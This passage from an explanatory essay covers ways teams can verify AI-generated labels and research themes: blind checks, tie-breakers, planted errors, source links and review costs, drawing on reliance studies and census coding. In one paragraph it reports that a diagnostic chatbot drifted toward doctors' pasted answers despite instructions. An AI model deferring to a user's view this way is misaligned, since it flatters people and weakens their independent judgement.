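The finding applies only loosely to design research. Endoscopists perform the same search many times a week, and each search has a correct answer, so a hospital can measure whether they are getting worse. A design researcher may analyse interviews only a few times a year, with different users and questions each time. She could get out of practice just as easily, but she and her manager might not notice because there is no detection rate for themes.

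There is more evidence on people who are still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI finished maths problems sooner but retained less, an effect that calculators and search engines had not had. The study's explanation is that students can hand over the reasoning to a chatbot as well, whereas with a calculator they still have to work out how to solve the problem. By the same logic, transcription software should do little harm to a junior researcher's skills, because she still has to work out what the patients meant, but asking a model for the themes removes that work.

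AI can also help people learn if it makes them do the thinking. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, describes a study in which practice questions written by a language model raised students' quiz accuracy from 73% to 89%.

For design teams, the risk is probably greatest with new staff. Senior researchers who check AI-generated themes learned to recognise weak ones by coding interviews by hand. A junior researcher who starts by approving AI output doesn't get that practice, yet may be responsible for checking it in five years. No study has yet followed design researchers long enough to see whether this happens.

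## Ways of checking AI work that keep judgement independent

A team can choose whether reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own, which is easier than making them less busy or less trusting. Suppose the hospital has AI label 1,000 patient comments as complaints or other remarks, and 100 of the labels are wrong. A reviewer reads every comment with its label and corrects 20 of the wrong ones, leaving 80. Because the reviewer changed only 2% of the labels, the team may think the AI is 98% accurate when it is 90% accurate.

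For some tasks, it is realistic to expect people to reject one in five wrong AI answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received neither payment nor feedback rejected 20.0% of the chatbot's wrong answers.

The team could do a blind check instead. It draws 200 comments at random, and an accurate coder labels them without seeing the AI's labels. The coder disagrees with the AI on about 20 comments, so the estimated error rate is 10%. If *p* is the share of disagreements and *n* is the number of comments checked, the 95% interval is roughly:

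*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives 10% plus or minus 4 points, or about 6% to 14%. To halve that margin, the team would have to check four times as many comments.

The blind check corrects only the errors in the sample, so 80 remain, as many as the reviewer left. But it took 200 judgements instead of 1,000, and the team now knows that the errors exist. The team can correct its totals statistically, rewrite the prompt and test it on new comments, or have people label everything.

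### Reading through the output

Statistics offices studied this problem long before language models, because census clerks had to turn written answers about people's work into codes. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) calls a check "dependent verification" when the second clerk sees the first clerk's code. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that these checkers left half of the wrong codes unchanged.

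In one sample from Sweden's 1965 census, checkers reduced the errors in an easy item, each person's relationship to the head of the household, from 19 to 9. For a harder item, each person's industry, they reduced the errors from 80 to 53, or by only 34%. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the three skilled coders who set the standard for counting errors sometimes disagreed.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Officials see one button to confirm a rating and another to change it, so they never have to record a judgement of their own.

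Managers can't tell from time logs whether reviewers are paying attention. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people checking emissions figures spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones.

If checkers remove a fixed share of the errors, halving the errors in the first draft also halves the errors that remain after checking. Lyberg imagines two groups of clerks, one that gets 10% of codes wrong and one that gets 20% wrong. Managers usually have the better group check the worse group's work. If checkers catch half the errors, this leaves 10% of codes wrong, but having the better group code and the worse group check leaves only 5% wrong. A design team may likewise gain more from a better prompt or model than from having a more senior person skim the output.

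A team that still wants to review everything can measure its catch rate by planting errors. It could change 50 correct labels and count how many the reviewer restores. If the reviewer restores ten, the catch rate is 20%. If the reviewer also corrects 20 real errors, the team can estimate that there were about 100 in total. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

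### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people make a judgement before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and judged whether the defendants were guilty. About half saw the AI assessment first, and the rest gave their own judgement first. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the statements. Across this and a second experiment, wrong AI support made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

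People who judged first hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong assessment, so this result mainly shows how AI sways people who see its assessment before judging. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that better show what happens when people see the AI's answer after giving their own. In one, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, and were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and could then revise their own. In the other, people had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered first followed wrong AI advice less often, but still followed some of it.

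Experienced professionals are also influenced by seeing a colleague's answer. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed mammograms from 1.1 million women in England, each examined by two readers. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% if they could. The difference in cancers found could have been due to chance. Screening centres chose their own procedure, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. The paper also cites a Dutch study in which separate readings found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% when the second reader saw the first one's decision. Separate readings also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

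Deciding before seeing the AI's answer has a drawback, because people also hold on to their own wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

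When the AI is more accurate than the person, it may matter little whether the person answers before or after seeing its analysis. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4, either seeing its analysis first or answering first. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, but doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though this could be chance too.

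The trial also suggests that the AI has to work without seeing the person's answer. Doctors who answered before using the AI pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but the chat logs suggested that it still drifted towards that view. A researcher who types "I think patients are afraid of losing their place, do you agree?" should expect the same. It is safer to give the AI only the research transcripts and compare its reading with the researcher's afterwards.

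### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

In the 1970 censuses, the US and Sweden had two clerks code the same answer separately and called in a third only if the first two disagreed. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rule with AI in place of one clerk. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

The researchers simulated this arrangement using ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. From answers people had given without AI, they calculated what every possible pair would have decided under the rule. They then compared this with how people had done when they received the AI's advice.

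Separate judgements were more accurate than judgements made with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Most of the benefit came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People given correct advice that contradicted their own view adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas a second person judging separately reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time.

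The rule did worse than advice when the AI was wrong. People who had been right at first kept their answer 80% of the time despite wrong advice, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because people often find the same cases hard. Overall, the rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the rule is more accurate than advice only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these datasets it was right 77% of the time.

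If a person is right a share *h* of the time, the AI is right a share *a* of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the rule's accuracy on a yes-or-no question is:

*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The terms cover the cases where the first two agree on the right answer, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. With coders who are 95% accurate and an AI that is 90% accurate, the result is 98.8%. The hospital's comments then look like this:

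| Arrangement | Human judgements | Wrong labels left | AI error rate the team would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 100 | Unknown |
| Reading everything, catching one error in five | 1,000 | 80 | 2% |
| Reading everything, catching half | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Blind check of 200 by an accurate coder | 200 | 80 | 10% (6% to 14%) |
| Separate judgements with a tie-breaker | 1,140 | 12 | 9% |

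The figure of 12 is optimistic, because people and AI tend to find the same comments difficult. The check may also require more than 140 extra judgements. Berger and colleagues found that a second person was needed for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

A team with one senior researcher can reserve that person for breaking ties. In Berger's analysis, when a strong performer broke the ties, weaker performers gained 17 points compared with taking AI advice. Lyberg's advice to have the best clerks do the first coding differs because his checkers, unlike these tie-breakers, saw the code they were checking.

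A majority vote can overrule the one coder who is right. Lyberg gives an example from the coding of causes of death, where the instructions give diagnosis X one code, but a later line gives it a different code if diagnosis Y is also present. Two clerks who haven't read that line will outvote the one who has. US health officials tested whether weaker coders generally dragged down better ones in this way and found they didn't, but Lyberg thinks it must happen now and then. AI could make it more common if the team forgets to put such an exception in the prompt.

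### Payment, feedback and explanations

Shaw and Nave tested whether payment and feedback would help people reject wrong answers from an AI. In their third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the AI's correct answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they weren't rejecting its answers indiscriminately.

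Payment and feedback probably helped mostly by making people think harder in general. When people solved a puzzle without the chatbot, they raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was available and wrong, accuracy rose only to 45.5%, so even with payment and feedback, people did much worse with a wrong chatbot than with none.

The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus without feedback and found no meaningful effect, so feedback may matter more. But they paid it only to the most accurate tenth of participants, so many may have thought it was out of reach.

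Design researchers rarely get immediate feedback, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. A team can create some feedback with a master set, Lyberg's term for a collection of items whose codes experts have already settled. Swedish census coders practised on one for two weeks in 1970. The hospital could mix 30 comments with settled codes into the reviewer's work and show the reviewer the results at the end of each day.

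The evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI is weak, although they are a popular remedy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI, for instance by giving explanations or stating how certain it is. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI model's advice. Adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice.

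Berger and colleagues also examined 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers. Separate judgements were more accurate in 11 of them and about equal in two. Explained advice was more accurate in the other three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People who can barely do a task gain from anything that makes them follow a better system. In one condition of the hotel-review study, the AI's answer came with random highlighting, and people did about as well as with separate judgements, so they can't have been learning much from the AI's reasons.

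Explanations can also do harm, as the written reasons did in the field experiment on screening ideas. Beck and colleagues cite another study, in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was right.

An AI's explanation is most likely to help if the reviewer can check it faster than redoing the task. For example, if the AI labels a comment as a complaint "because she says she rang three times", the reviewer can look for those words. A reason like "because the tone shows frustration" sounds convincing but doesn't point to anything specific to check. There is better evidence for asking reviewers to give their own reasons, which led students to accept fewer flawed suggestions for their research proposals.

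### Links to the source

The easiest safeguard is to link every finding to the transcript passages it is based on. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the transcript, and a reader can open the passage to see who said them and what came before. Without links, a manager who doubts the finding that "patients fear losing their place" would have to search twelve transcripts.

Links to a source don't ensure that people interpret it correctly. In Beck's experiment, people missed most of the errors they could catch only by applying the reporting rules, even though the rules and the company's table were on the same screen as the AI's figure.

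Links from findings to transcripts also cover only what the AI included, so they can't reveal what it left out. To find omissions, the team has to start with the transcripts and check them against the findings. It can list the participants whom no finding cites, or pick passages at random and check whether the report accounts for them.

### What independence costs

At the speeds people worked in the experiment on AI-suggested codes, a blind check of 200 comments takes three hours and reviewing all 1,000 takes roughly 18 hours. But the blind check needs a good coder, whose time is expensive, while a team might give the review to someone junior.

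A second judgement is also wasted if the first was nearly always right. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, found 46 studies in which a second radiologist reread scans. The share of discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. At those rates, 1,000 comments would produce between four and 220 disagreements. The hospital can use a small blind check to estimate its own rate before paying for more.

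The expert also makes mistakes. Lyberg reports that some coders changed more than 10% of their own codes when they recoded the same material. Suppose the hospital's coder mislabels 5% of comments, independently of the AI. The blind check of 200 will then produce about 28 disagreements instead of 20, and the AI will appear to be wrong 14% of the time. A second person should therefore settle the disagreements without knowing which label came from the AI. In this example, that person would find about 19 AI errors and nine human ones, but would not see the one comment that both got wrong.

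A random sample can easily miss a rare but serious error. If three of the 1,000 comments describe a cancelled cancer appointment that nobody told the patient about, and the AI files all three under "other remarks", a sample of 200 has a 51% chance of containing none of them. Even a sample with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. The team should also search all the comments for words such as "cancer" and "emergency" and read the matches. It should leave these matches out of the error estimate because they aren't a random selection.

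The strongest argument against human checks is that they can lower accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person overruling it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians diagnosing difficult kidney cases included the right answer in their top three 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. The clinicians often rejected or overlooked correct advice, but the AI rarely led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

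A tie-breaker doesn't solve this problem. For the hotel reviews, the formula for separate judgements gives an accuracy of about 69%, far below the AI's 87%. A team that finds such a gap in a blind check should keep the AI's labels, except for the kinds of comment where people do better. The team needs the blind check first because reviewers may think the AI is usually right only because they miss its errors.

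### Matching the check to the work

When the right answer is easy to look up, as with quotations and links, a program that compares the words will do most of the checking. A blind sample suits large sets of labels that take some judgement, particularly if the team only needs a total, but it is less useful when each item matters. If one figure for the effect of text reminders will decide the budget, two people, or a person and an AI, should extract it separately, and someone else should settle any difference. RAISE lets teams choose between verifying outputs and validating the tool. Validation looks safer for errors that are hard to spot, because reviewers often miss them.

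How much the hospital checks should also depend on how easily it can reverse the decision. If the AI misread some comments, the hospital can reword a reminder the next week, so 50 blind labels may be enough. A fee for missed appointments could keep poorer patients away before anyone notices, so the hospital should pay for separate judgements of the evidence for the fee.

Themes have no error rate, and a vote would be a poor way to choose between interpretations. The team can still keep its reading separate from the AI's by having one researcher read three or four of the twelve transcripts and write down what seems to be going on before anyone opens the AI's version. If the researcher noticed fear of losing a place and the AI reported a confusing website, neither has been proved wrong, but the team knows which passages to reread and what to ask the next patient.
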